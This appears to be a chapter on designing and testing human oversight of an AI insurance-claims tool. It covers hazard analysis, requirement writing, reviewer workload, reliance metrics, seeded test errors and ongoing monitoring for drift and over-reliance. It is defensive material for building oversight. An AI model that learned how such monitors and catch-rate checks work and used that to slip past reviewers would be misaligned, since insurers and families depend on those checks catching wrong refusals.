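The fourth step often adds requirements about feedback. Suppose a reviewer clicks "hold" and the button turns grey, but the network has lost the command. The reviewer believes the payment is safe and moves on. The tool should therefore confirm on the screen that it has received each hold. The *STPA Handbook* also warns that when several people can stop a process, each may assume that somebody else will do it. If every reviewer can halt the tool, their training has to make clear that each should act without waiting for the others.

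*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI and suggests that badly timed commands could be particularly hard to handle, because people and AI can work at very different speeds. Holding small payments until five o'clock is a simple remedy because it gives a reviewer time to act.

In STPA, analysts assume the worst case, so they list a dangerous command even if a safeguard already exists, and they don't estimate its probability. This makes STPA useful for rare disasters, which an expected-cost calculation handles badly. But the insurer can't use it to decide whether to spend its next $10,000 guarding against forged invoices or lost holds, so it still needs the cost figures.

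### Assigning authority

Once the designers know where a person has to act, they need to specify how the tool involves that person. Cheng and Cheng divide this into when, who, what and where. Their scheme takes in a point at which software may need a person, and produces a rule for handling the request. For refusals, the rule might be:

- When: the tool recommends refusing a claim.
- Who: a trained reviewer on duty. The rule names the role, and the software looks up who holds it that day, so nobody has to rewrite the rule when a reviewer leaves.
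- What: approve or change the decision. At other points, a person might only supply a fact or watch.
- Where: in the claims queue. An alarm about the whole tool should go to the manager's phone instead.

Cheng and Cheng recommend keeping such rules in a separate component, so that an organisation can change a rule once for all its software. They describe this design but do not test it. The four headings don't cover how long the tool waits or what it does if nobody answers, so the insurer also has to add these.

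People may also misunderstand a role that the organisation has assigned correctly. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer again, which they couldn't finish and found frustrating. One said the layout had led them back into old grading habits. When four groups designed their own screens, two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and provided only a button to finish the whole job.

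The insurer's reviewers could make the same mistake with the 550 small payments that the tool holds each day. Their instructions should be to audit 20 chosen at random and look into any that a colleague has reported, but not to review the rest.

### From responsibility gaps to requirements

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, by Zhenyu Mao and colleagues, presents a method that looks for missing requirements where nobody can properly answer for what the software does. The method starts from a description of the system and the people around it.

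The designers first rate how often people can intervene and how much of the software's reasoning they can see. Rating each as high or low gives four system patterns. For example, if people can seldom intervene but can see much of the reasoning, the pattern is "review and approve". The designers then classify people by their authority and by how they interact with the software, which gives five common roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. A table of patterns against roles lists a likely responsibility gap in each of its 20 cells. The designers look up the cells that apply to their software, write requirements to close those gaps, and record which gap each requirement came from.

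Mao and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that suggests changes to contracts at a law firm. People can seldom steer it or see its reasons. A paralegal approves the suggestions, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The table shows that the paralegal has to answer for changes without the means to judge them, and that the paralegal and the lawyer may each leave responsibility to the other. The resulting requirements include showing sources for every suggestion, keeping detailed logs, and having the lawyer audit them periodically.

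These requirements still need fit criteria. Under one of them, the paralegal must verify that each change has "adequate evidence", but two careful people could disagree about what is adequate.

The method also usually assigns a single pattern to each system, but the claims tool needs two. Its refusals fit "review and approve", while it makes small payments with almost no human involvement. The table lists a risk for this second pattern, which is that several people may share responsibility without anyone accepting it. The insurer has already addressed this risk by making the manager responsible for payments that no reviewer sees.

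Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each wrote requirements for two imaginary medical programs, once with a standard method that works from goals and obstacles, and once with the same method plus the analysis of patterns, roles and gaps. Two experts who didn't know which method each person had used rated the results from 1 to 5:

| What the experts rated | Standard method | With the added analysis |
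|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Process traceability (can a reader follow the reasoning?) | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Representational traceability (does the document link gaps to requirements?) | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance to the expected format | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

Participants preferred the added analysis, which scored higher on six of the seven items and took only about a minute and a half longer on average. But completeness barely improved, so the method seems to help people write requirements that fit together more than it helps them find ones they would have missed.

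Everyone in the study also used the standard method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Mao and colleagues reported the experts' ratings without a significance test, and they have not tried the method in a real project. No one built the programs to see whether the better-rated requirements led to better oversight.

### Sentences that someone can check

Most people write requirements in ordinary language, which is easy to read but often ambiguous. In *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (2009), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues proposed five sentence patterns to reduce this ambiguity and tried them on aircraft engine requirements.

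| Pattern | Used for | Example from the claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| The … shall … | Something that always applies | The tool shall record every recommendation. |
| When …, the … shall … | An event | When a reviewer holds a payment, the tool shall confirm the hold. |
| While …, the … shall … | A state that lasts | While a manager is investigating a fault, the tool shall send no letters. |
| If …, then the … shall … | Something unwanted | If the tool can't read a page, then the tool shall ask a reviewer to read it. |
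| Where …, the … shall … | An optional feature | Where the insurer has bought the fraud detector, the tool shall give a reason for each flag. |

*Requirements Engineering I* (Glinz, 2019) shows a similar template that ends with a restriction, such as a time limit. In one of its examples, a turnstile must receive the command to unlock within 100 milliseconds of sensing a valid card, a delay that a tester can measure.

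*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) uses this style to specify when a DroneResponse drone should ask for help. When the drone is confident enough that it has seen a victim and its vision software is reliable in the current conditions, it starts tracking and informs the operator. When it is equally confident but the software is unreliable, it asks for permission first. For example, a drone might be 43% confident where the rule requires 40%, but its training data might have included too little snow for that figure to be reliable on a snowy day. Abraham and colleagues had not yet tested the thresholds, but their rule is still a good model for the claims tool, whose confidence scores can also be unreliable in conditions that its training data didn't cover.

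The same approach can fix the requirement "A human shall be in the loop", which doesn't specify which person, for which decisions or at what moment. "A reviewer shall approve refusals" specifies the person and the decision, but the reviewer could still approve a refusal a week after the letter went out. An event pattern specifies the order: "When the tool recommends a refusal, the tool shall hold the letter until a trained reviewer has approved it." A tester can now run 200 refusals through the tool and look for letters sent before approval. A separate sentence, starting with "If no reviewer has answered", has to specify what the tool does in that case.

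Even with these sentences, a reviewer could approve everything without reading it, because the patterns make a requirement clear but don't ensure that it is sufficient. The insurer also needs to set a requirement for the result of the review, such as the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct, and to require that reviewers have enough time to achieve it.

### A specification for the claims tool

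The following twelve requirements state the earlier design decisions in this form. The numbers suit the invented insurer, and a real insurer would need its own. A seeded error is a known error that the insurer places among real cases to measure the catch rate.

| Requirement | Fit criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **R1, automation.** When the tool finds a claim under $500 valid, the tool shall hold the payment until the first five o'clock at least three hours away, then pay unless a reviewer has stopped it. | In a test with 200 payments, none leaves early, and none that a reviewer stopped leaves at all. | Stopping a payment is easier than recovering one. |
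| **R2, automation.** When the tool finds a claim of $500 or more valid, the tool shall wait for a reviewer's approval before paying. | In a test with 200 such claims, no payment leaves without a recorded approval. | The trial that found a 2% error rate covered only small payments. |
| **R3, automation.** While a flood warning covers a claim's postcode, the tool shall wait for a reviewer's approval before paying that claim, whatever its size. | In a test with 50 claims from such postcodes, the tool pays none by itself. | The tool's scores may be wrong for flood claims. |
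| **R4, confirmation.** When the tool recommends a refusal, the tool shall hold the letter until a trained reviewer has opened the deciding page and approved the refusal. | In a test with 200 refusals, no letter leaves before the reviewer has done both. | A wrong refusal can cost a family thousands of dollars. |
| **R5, confirmation.** If no reviewer has answered within two working days, then the tool shall keep holding the letter, pass the claim to a second reviewer and alert the manager. | In a test with 50 unanswered refusals, no letter leaves, and all 50 reach a second reviewer and the manager within an hour of the deadline. | Silence may only mean that the reviewer is ill. |
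| **R6, confirmation.** The reviewers shall correct at least 60% of the tool's wrong refusals. | Each quarter, reviewers correct at least 60 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly change no more than 1% of correct refusals. | A reviewer can satisfy R4 without reading the page. |
| **R7, override.** When a reviewer changes a verdict on a claim of up to $50,000, the tool shall carry out the change without a supervisor's approval and cancel its own pending action. | In a test with 100 changes, none waits for a supervisor, and each customer gets exactly one letter or payment. | Reviewers avoid overrides that cost them time, and a forgotten action could pay a customer twice. |
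| **R8, override.** When any reviewer halts the tool, the tool shall stop sending letters and money within one minute and stay halted until a manager approves a restart. | In a monthly drill, nothing leaves after 60 seconds, and a reviewer's attempt to restart the tool fails. | A single fault can affect hundreds of claims. |
| **R9, workload.** The insurer shall assign each reviewer no more than 35 files in a 7.5-hour day. | Work records for the quarter show no reviewer with more than 35 on any day. | At 12 minutes a file, this leaves half an hour for breaks and questions. |
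| **R10, responsibility.** When the software company supplies an update, the manager shall release it only after signing the results of a test on 500 old claims. | Every version in the log has a signed result with an earlier date. | Otherwise each company can assume that the other has checked. |
| **R11, records.** The tool shall store its recommendation, the pages it showed and the reviewer's actions for at least six months, and for as long as the customer can appeal. | An auditor can reconstruct 50 out of 50 randomly chosen decisions from the records alone. | The insurer can't judge a disputed decision without knowing what the reviewer saw. |
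| **R12, fallback.** If the tool has been unavailable for 30 minutes, then the insurer shall pass urgent claims to reviewers who work without it. | In a drill every six months, reviewers decide 20 urgent claims without the tool within one working day. | Some families can't wait, and reviewers need to keep up the skill. |

Writing R1 exposed a flaw in the original plan to hold small payments until five o'clock. A payment that the tool approved at 4:55 would have been held for only five minutes, so R1 requires a hold of at least three hours.

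The software company can build most of these requirements into the tool, but the insurer has to meet R6, R9 and R12 with its own staff. A contract that covered only the software would leave out those three requirements.

The 60% in R6 is a choice that somebody has to defend. Suppose the tool recommends 150 refusals a day and 6% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of those nine errors, three or four families a day are still wrongly refused. Because the requirement states the figure, the directors can estimate the number of wrong refusals and decide whether to accept it, pay for second reviews or improve the tool.

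### Review time against throughput

The directors have also promised that customers will normally get a decision within two working days. This conflicts with the limit of 35 files a day per reviewer. Each day, reviewers receive 150 refusals and 300 larger payments from the tool and audit 20 small payments, a total of 470 files. Five reviewers can handle only 175. After one working week, nearly 1,500 files would be waiting.

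Raising the limit to 94 files a day would clear the queue in theory, but reviewers would have less than five minutes for each file and would probably fall short of the catch rate in R6. Keeping every requirement as written would take 14 reviewers. The nine extra reviewers would cost $16,200 a day, at $1,800 each (90 reviews at $20).

The insurer can instead change which payments need approval. A properly read file now costs about $51, so the threshold above which a review pays for itself rises from about 10% to 23%. Suppose that 40 of the 300 larger payments are either above $5,000 or at least 23% likely to be wrong. The insurer could rewrite R2 to cover only those:

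"When the tool finds a claim valid, and the claim is above $5,000 or the tool has at least a 23% chance of being wrong about it, the tool shall wait for a reviewer's approval before paying."

The other 260 would go out under the veto rule in R1. Reviewers would then have 210 files a day (150 refusals, 40 payments and 20 audits), exactly enough work for six people.

This solution results in some extra wrong payments. If the tool is wrong about 3% of the 260, it makes about eight errors a day, and reviewers would have caught about five of them. Catching those five would take eight more reviewers, who would cost $14,400 a day, so each caught error would have to save the insurer about $3,000 to cover that cost. That is unlikely, because none of these payments exceeds $5,000 and most are far smaller.

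This works only if the tool's scores are accurate for larger payments. Until a trial has confirmed that, the insurer should keep the original R2 and let larger payments wait when reviewers fall behind. Refusals should get the full 12 minutes even if that means missing the two-day promise, because a late decision usually does a family less harm than a wrong refusal. The insurer should put this order of priority in the specification so that team leaders don't have to decide it during a storm.

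### Evidence for changing the division

The insurer should decide what would justify a change before it sees the figures, because a manager with a long queue will find almost any result encouraging. Its rules might look like this:

| Evidence | Change |
|---|---|
| Experts decide 400 claims between $500 and $750 again without seeing the verdict, and find no more than eight errors | The directors may let the tool pay these claims under the veto rule |
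| A month's audit of 400 small payments finds 24 or more errors | The manager stops automatic payment for the kinds of claim affected |
| Reviewers correct fewer than 40 of 100 seeded errors | A second reviewer reads every refusal, and the manager lowers the daily limit on files |
| Reviewers change more than a fifth of the verdicts on one kind of claim in a week | A team leader suspends the tool for that kind of claim |

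With eight errors in 400 claims, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. Even at 4%, the expected loss is $16 a claim, which is less than a review costs. Twenty-four errors would be three times the rate in the original trial, which would be a sign that the claims or the tool had changed.

The last rule follows a suggestion by Cheng and Cheng that frequent overrides may signal a need for tighter limits or a better model.

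Increasing automation requires months of evidence and a decision by the directors, but a team leader can reduce it after one bad week. Waiting too long to automate wastes some of the insurer's reviewer time, while automating too early could harm many customers before anyone notices.

The insurer should also review the specification whenever the tool's abilities change, even if its error rate stays the same. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, proposes that safeguards must always match a system's abilities and autonomy. If they no longer do, the organisation must strengthen them or restrict what the system may do. Suppose an update allows the claims tool to e-mail plumbers and order inspections. None of the twelve requirements covers those actions, so the insurer should keep them switched off until it has added them to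 its list of decisions and repeated the steps.

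## Testing and monitoring the division of control

The insurer now has to check whether the tool and its reviewers meet the specification, both before launch and during use. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect because the software logs every click, but the insurer can learn very little from it alone.

### Why an override rate isn't enough

If the tool is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 3% of its recommendations, the same rate as a reviewer who overrides 3% at random. The table compares a careful and a careless reviewer who each handle 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong.

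| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 3 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Correct final decisions | 99.4% | 94.2% |

With a careless reviewer, the final decisions are worse than the tool's own. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) express final accuracy as the share of cases in which a person rightly follows the advice plus the share in which they rightly override it. If a tool is right 97% of the time and people override it in 3% of cases, final accuracy can range from 94%, when every override is wrong, to 100%, when every override is right.

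Final accuracy can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it can rise just because people follow the advice more often. If the careless reviewer stopped overriding, accuracy would rise from 94.2% to 97%, even though the reviewer would catch none of the AI's errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the term "AI floor" for the score someone can get by handing in the AI's own output. Here the floor is 97%, so a perfect reviewer would score only three percentage points higher than one who accepts every output unread.

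*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that shows why results for right and wrong advice need to be analysed separately. Adding explanations improved people's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0% of cases) as with them (37.7%), so the higher score isn't evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

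### Measures that tell reviewers apart

Suppose a reviewer works through 200 old claims for which experts have established the right answer. For each claim, the reviewer records a first judgement, sees the tool's verdict, and then makes a final decision to pay or refuse.

| First judgement | Tool's verdict | Claims | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
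| Right | Wrong | 28 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |

The insurer can calculate four measures from these results. The last two come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | Formula | Result | What the insurer must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | wrong verdicts corrected ÷ all wrong verdicts | 14/40 = 35% | Verdict, final decision, right answer |
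| Rate of spoiling correct outputs | right verdicts changed to wrong decisions ÷ all right verdicts | 9/160 = 5.6% | The same |
| Relative AI reliance | own errors corrected after right advice ÷ own errors that met right advice | 21/30 = 70% | The same, plus the first judgement |
| Relative self-reliance | right first judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ right first judgements that met wrong advice | 14/28 = 50% | The same, plus the first judgement |

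The reviewer let 26 of the tool's 40 errors through. In 14 of these cases, the reviewer started with the right answer but switched to the tool's wrong one. In the other 12, the reviewer had already made the same mistake as the tool. The catch rate doesn't distinguish between these groups, but they need different remedies. Showing better evidence on the screen might help the reviewer keep a right answer, while correcting the shared mistakes probably requires training or a phone call to the plumber.

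Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first judgement agrees with the AI's advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Their two ratios are worth reporting separately because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to correct their own errors when explanations included examples than when they listed features. However, people given explanations with examples were less likely to keep a right answer than people given no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

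The ratios have practical limits. The 50% above comes from only 28 claims, so the true figure could be from about 31% to 69%. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real jobs don't include a separate first judgement, and that asking for one may make people reluctant to change it. The insurer could therefore use the ratios in tests and on the sample of claims where the tool hides its verdict at first, and rely on the catch rate elsewhere.

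A low catch rate can also mean that nobody could have found the errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all of a tool's errors were random and undetectable, the best policy would be to follow whichever was more accurate on average, the person or the tool.

Researchers haven't settled on a common set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. Measures with the same name can also be calculated differently. On the 200 claims, over-reliance is 65% as a share of the tool's errors (26 of 40). It is 24% (14 of 58) under a formula in the review that counts only the right answers the person gave up and divides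 them by all initial disagreements. An insurer that compares its reviewers with published figures first has to check which formula was used.

Few comparable figures exist for professionals. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. According to the review, most of the experiments measured one-off interactions, so they show little about how reliance changes over months of use.

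### Two standards of success

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: people take over when the system fails, people detect its errors, or people and the system together do better than either alone. An organisation can check the first by running a drill and the second by measuring the share of errors people catch. To check the third, it has to choose what to compare the combined performance with.

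One standard is that the reviewer and the tool together beat the tool alone, which shows whether the reviewers improve on what the insurer would get without them. Another is that they do no worse than the reviewer alone, which shows whether introducing the tool did any harm. The same result can pass one standard and fail the other, as in these invented accuracy figures for 1,000 claims:

| Claims | Tool alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with the tool |
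|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with handwritten reports | 70% | 85% | 78% |
| 900 others | 96.7% | 92% | 95% |
| All 1,000 | 94.0% | 91.3% | 93.3% |

On handwritten claims, the reviewer improves on the tool's accuracy but is sometimes misled by its wrong verdicts. On other claims, the tool improves the reviewer's accuracy, but the reviewer overrides some of its correct verdicts. The average accuracy of the two together falls between that of the reviewer alone and the tool alone, as it often does in experiments.

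Both standards fail in some cases because the reviewer can't reliably tell which of the two is right. If reviewers decided the handwritten claims without seeing the tool's verdict and the tool decided the rest, accuracy would be 95.5%, higher than any figure in the bottom row.

The word "complementarity" can leave it unclear which standard someone has used. Schoeffer and colleagues use it to mean that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, while Schemmer and colleagues reserve "complementary team performance" for doing better than either alone. A software company could truthfully advertise complementarity in the first sense for handwritten claims, even though its customers would be better off turning the tool off for those claims.

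For refusals, the insurer should require both standards and count wrong refusals separately from wrong payments. A family has a fair complaint if the tool made an experienced reviewer more likely to refuse a valid claim. The insurer should also decide in advance how much decline still counts as "no worse", as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, because a small test can easily miss a real decline.

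### Seeded errors

In daily work, the insurer doesn't know which recommendations are wrong, so it can't calculate a catch rate. Experts could decide a sample of claims again, but at an error rate of 3%, they would have to review about 1,700 to find 50 errors. Seeding the recommendations with known errors solves this problem. A reviewer who approves everything unread catches none of them, so their catch rate is zero. Anthropic's test of how often people block a dangerous command used the same method.

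Airports have the longest experience with planting test cases among real ones. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the object was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without the fake. If not, staff examine the bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the fakes also make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. At many airports, EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few fakes.

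In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fakes also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of fakes found was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item.

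Screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the fakes, so a seeded catch rate is better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through. Screeners also found more fakes over the years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just got to know the images. The study had no comparison group without fakes, so it couldn't measure how much adding fakes improves detection.

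There are four main objections to seeded errors:

- Fakes can look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they found 34% to have visible flaws or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People may learn to spot the test instead of the threat.
- Seeding involves deception. The airport's screeners knew that fake images were measuring their performance, though not when one would appear. The insurer can likewise tell reviewers that seeded claims exist and what it will do with the results.
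- Tests disrupt the work. At about $51 for a properly read file, 100 seeded claims cost $5,100 a quarter. The tool must also stop any letter or payment for a seeded claim, and keep these claims out of its training data.
- The error rate becomes artificial. People search harder when errors are common, so a test in which a quarter of the files are wrong would flatter the reviewers. Spreading 100 seeded errors over a quarter's 9,450 refusals only raises the share of wrong ones from 6% to about 7%.

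Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious object was not a fake may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Reviewers might relax in the same way if the claims tool displayed "this is not a test", so it should identify only the seeded claims, and only after the reviewer has decided.

The best seeded errors are probably real ones. The insurer can take old claims that the tool got wrong, change the names and dates, and show them to reviewers with the tool's original verdict and evidence. It should replace any that every reviewer catches. It should also mix in disguised claims that the tool got right, to measure how often reviewers override correct verdicts.

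### How many seeded errors

Suppose the insurer wants to show before launch that its reviewers catch more than 60% of errors, and tests them on 50 seeded errors. Catching 31 (62%) would not be enough, because reviewers whose true rate is 60% would often do that well by luck. The usual approach is to require a result that such reviewers would reach less than 5% of the time.

If the true rate is exactly 60% and each error is an independent trial, the number caught, X, follows the binomial distribution:

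P(X ≥ k) = sum from i = k to 50 of C(50, i) · 0.6^i · 0.4^(50−i)

C(50, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of 50. For k = 36 the probability is 5.4%, which is slightly too high, and for k = 37 it is 2.8%. The reviewers must therefore catch at least 37 of the 50, or 74%. With 100 seeded errors, they must catch at least 69.

A small test also fails many good reviewers. The table gives the chance of passing for different true catch rates.

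| True catch rate | 50 errors, 37 needed | 100 errors, 69 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 4% |
| 70% | 33% | 63% |
| 75% | 64% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | over 99% |

The quarterly criterion in the specification, 60 of 100, is much looser. Reviewers with a true rate of 55% would pass it nearly one time in five. That is acceptable for a routine check repeated every three months, but the insurer should require 69 of 100 before launch. Similar errors also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If 20 of the 50 errors involve the same plumber's handwriting, one reviewer who can't read it may miss them all.

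These numbers apply to the reviewers as a group. With six reviewers, 100 seeded errors come to about 17 each, and a reviewer who catches 60% in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of them. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison of individual screeners required about 100 fake images per screener, and that decisions with consequences for the screener required 214 on average. At 17 a quarter, the insurer would need about three years to reach 214 per reviewer, so it shouldn't base anyone's pay on the results.

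### Checklists and experiments

A company covered by the EU's AI Act also has to show that its oversight meets the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test this. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that there is a stop button or that overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs.

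Checklists are inexpensive and familiar, but an organisation can complete every item even when its oversight doesn't work. The physicians who followed planted errors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so they would have met a checklist's training requirement. Empirical tests measure whether oversight works, but they need specialists in experimental design, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

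Some legal duties are hard to test by either method. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, including fair treatment, but fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option. The insurer avoids some of this problem by writing its fit criteria before it sees the results.

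Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. However, a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be better to choose the method according to the requirement:

| What the insurer has to show | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Something exists, such as a log or a trained deputy | Checklist |
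| A control works, such as halting the tool within a minute | Drill |
| Reviewers notice errors | Seeded errors under a normal workload |
| The tool doesn't make reviewers worse | The same claims with and without the verdict, given to randomly chosen reviewers |

The last two tests are expensive for a small company. An industry body could run them once for a common product and publish the results, but each company would still have to check its own workload.

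### Monitoring in use

A division of control that passed every test may still fail months later. The tool's accuracy can change because the software company updated it or because customers started sending photographs instead of invoices. The reviewers may also have become quicker, more tired or more trusting of the tool. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for the search for such patterns across many cases, which is the manager's job at the insurer.

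Most warning signs have an innocent explanation as well, so each one needs a follow-up check.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find more errors | Chance, or a few unusual claims | Audit more claims of the same kind |
| Overrides of one kind of claim double | Reviewers heard about one bad case | Experts decide some of them again, without seeing who was right |
| Time per refusal falls from 12 minutes to seven | A better screen | Compare the catch rate before and after |
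| One reviewer overrides far more than the others | That reviewer gets the hardest files | Give everyone the same 30 old claims |

Time per case is most useful alongside the catch rate, since a shorter time is an improvement if the catch rate stays the same. The time of day also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of fake-image results at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of items that screeners detected fell after only ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift continued. The insurer should spread its seeded claims evenly over the day and combine several quarters of results before comparing mornings with afternoons.

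Some differences between reviewers are due to chance. A reviewer who checks 1,575 refusals a quarter and overrides 3% on average will make between about 34 and 61 overrides in most quarters. A reviewer who makes 126 is clearly doing something different but may be the best in the office, and only the follow-up check can show whether that is so.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, also proposes measuring how long people take to resolve a problem and how much mental effort oversight requires. For the insurer, the time between the first report of a fault and the suspension of the tool may matter as much as the catch rate, since the reviewers handle 150 refusals every day.

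The insurer has set rules for which results should lower the degree of automation, but it should also check how often each rule would be triggered. One rule stops automatic payment when a month's audit of 400 small payments finds at least 24 errors. If the true error rate rose from 2% to 5%, the rule would stop payments in only about one month in five. A warning at 15 errors would detect the same rise about 90% of the time in the first month, and would give a false alarm about once in five years if the rate stayed at 2%. The manager could investigate at 15 errors and stop automatic payments at 24.

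Rules based on small numbers of verdicts can cause false alarms. Suppose a team leader suspends the tool for any kind of claim in which reviewers change more than a fifth of the week's verdicts. The insurer tracks 40 kinds with five verdicts each, so two changes in one kind are enough for a suspension. If reviewers normally change 6% of verdicts, this would happen by chance more than once a week on average. Waiting until each kind has 20 verdicts would cut this to about one false alarm for every 175 times the rule is applied to a kind of claim.

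Lowering the degree of automation also gives reviewers more work, which a trigger can't prevent. If the manager sent all 550 daily small payments to reviewers, the insurer would need about 16 more people at 35 files a day each. Without them, the catch rate would fall just when the tool was making more mistakes. Restricting the change to the affected claims is usually better. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital committee that limits an AI system to certain groups of patients. If the fault affects only the 40 small payments a day with handwritten reports, one extra reviewer can handle nearly all of them, and the rest can wait until the next morning.
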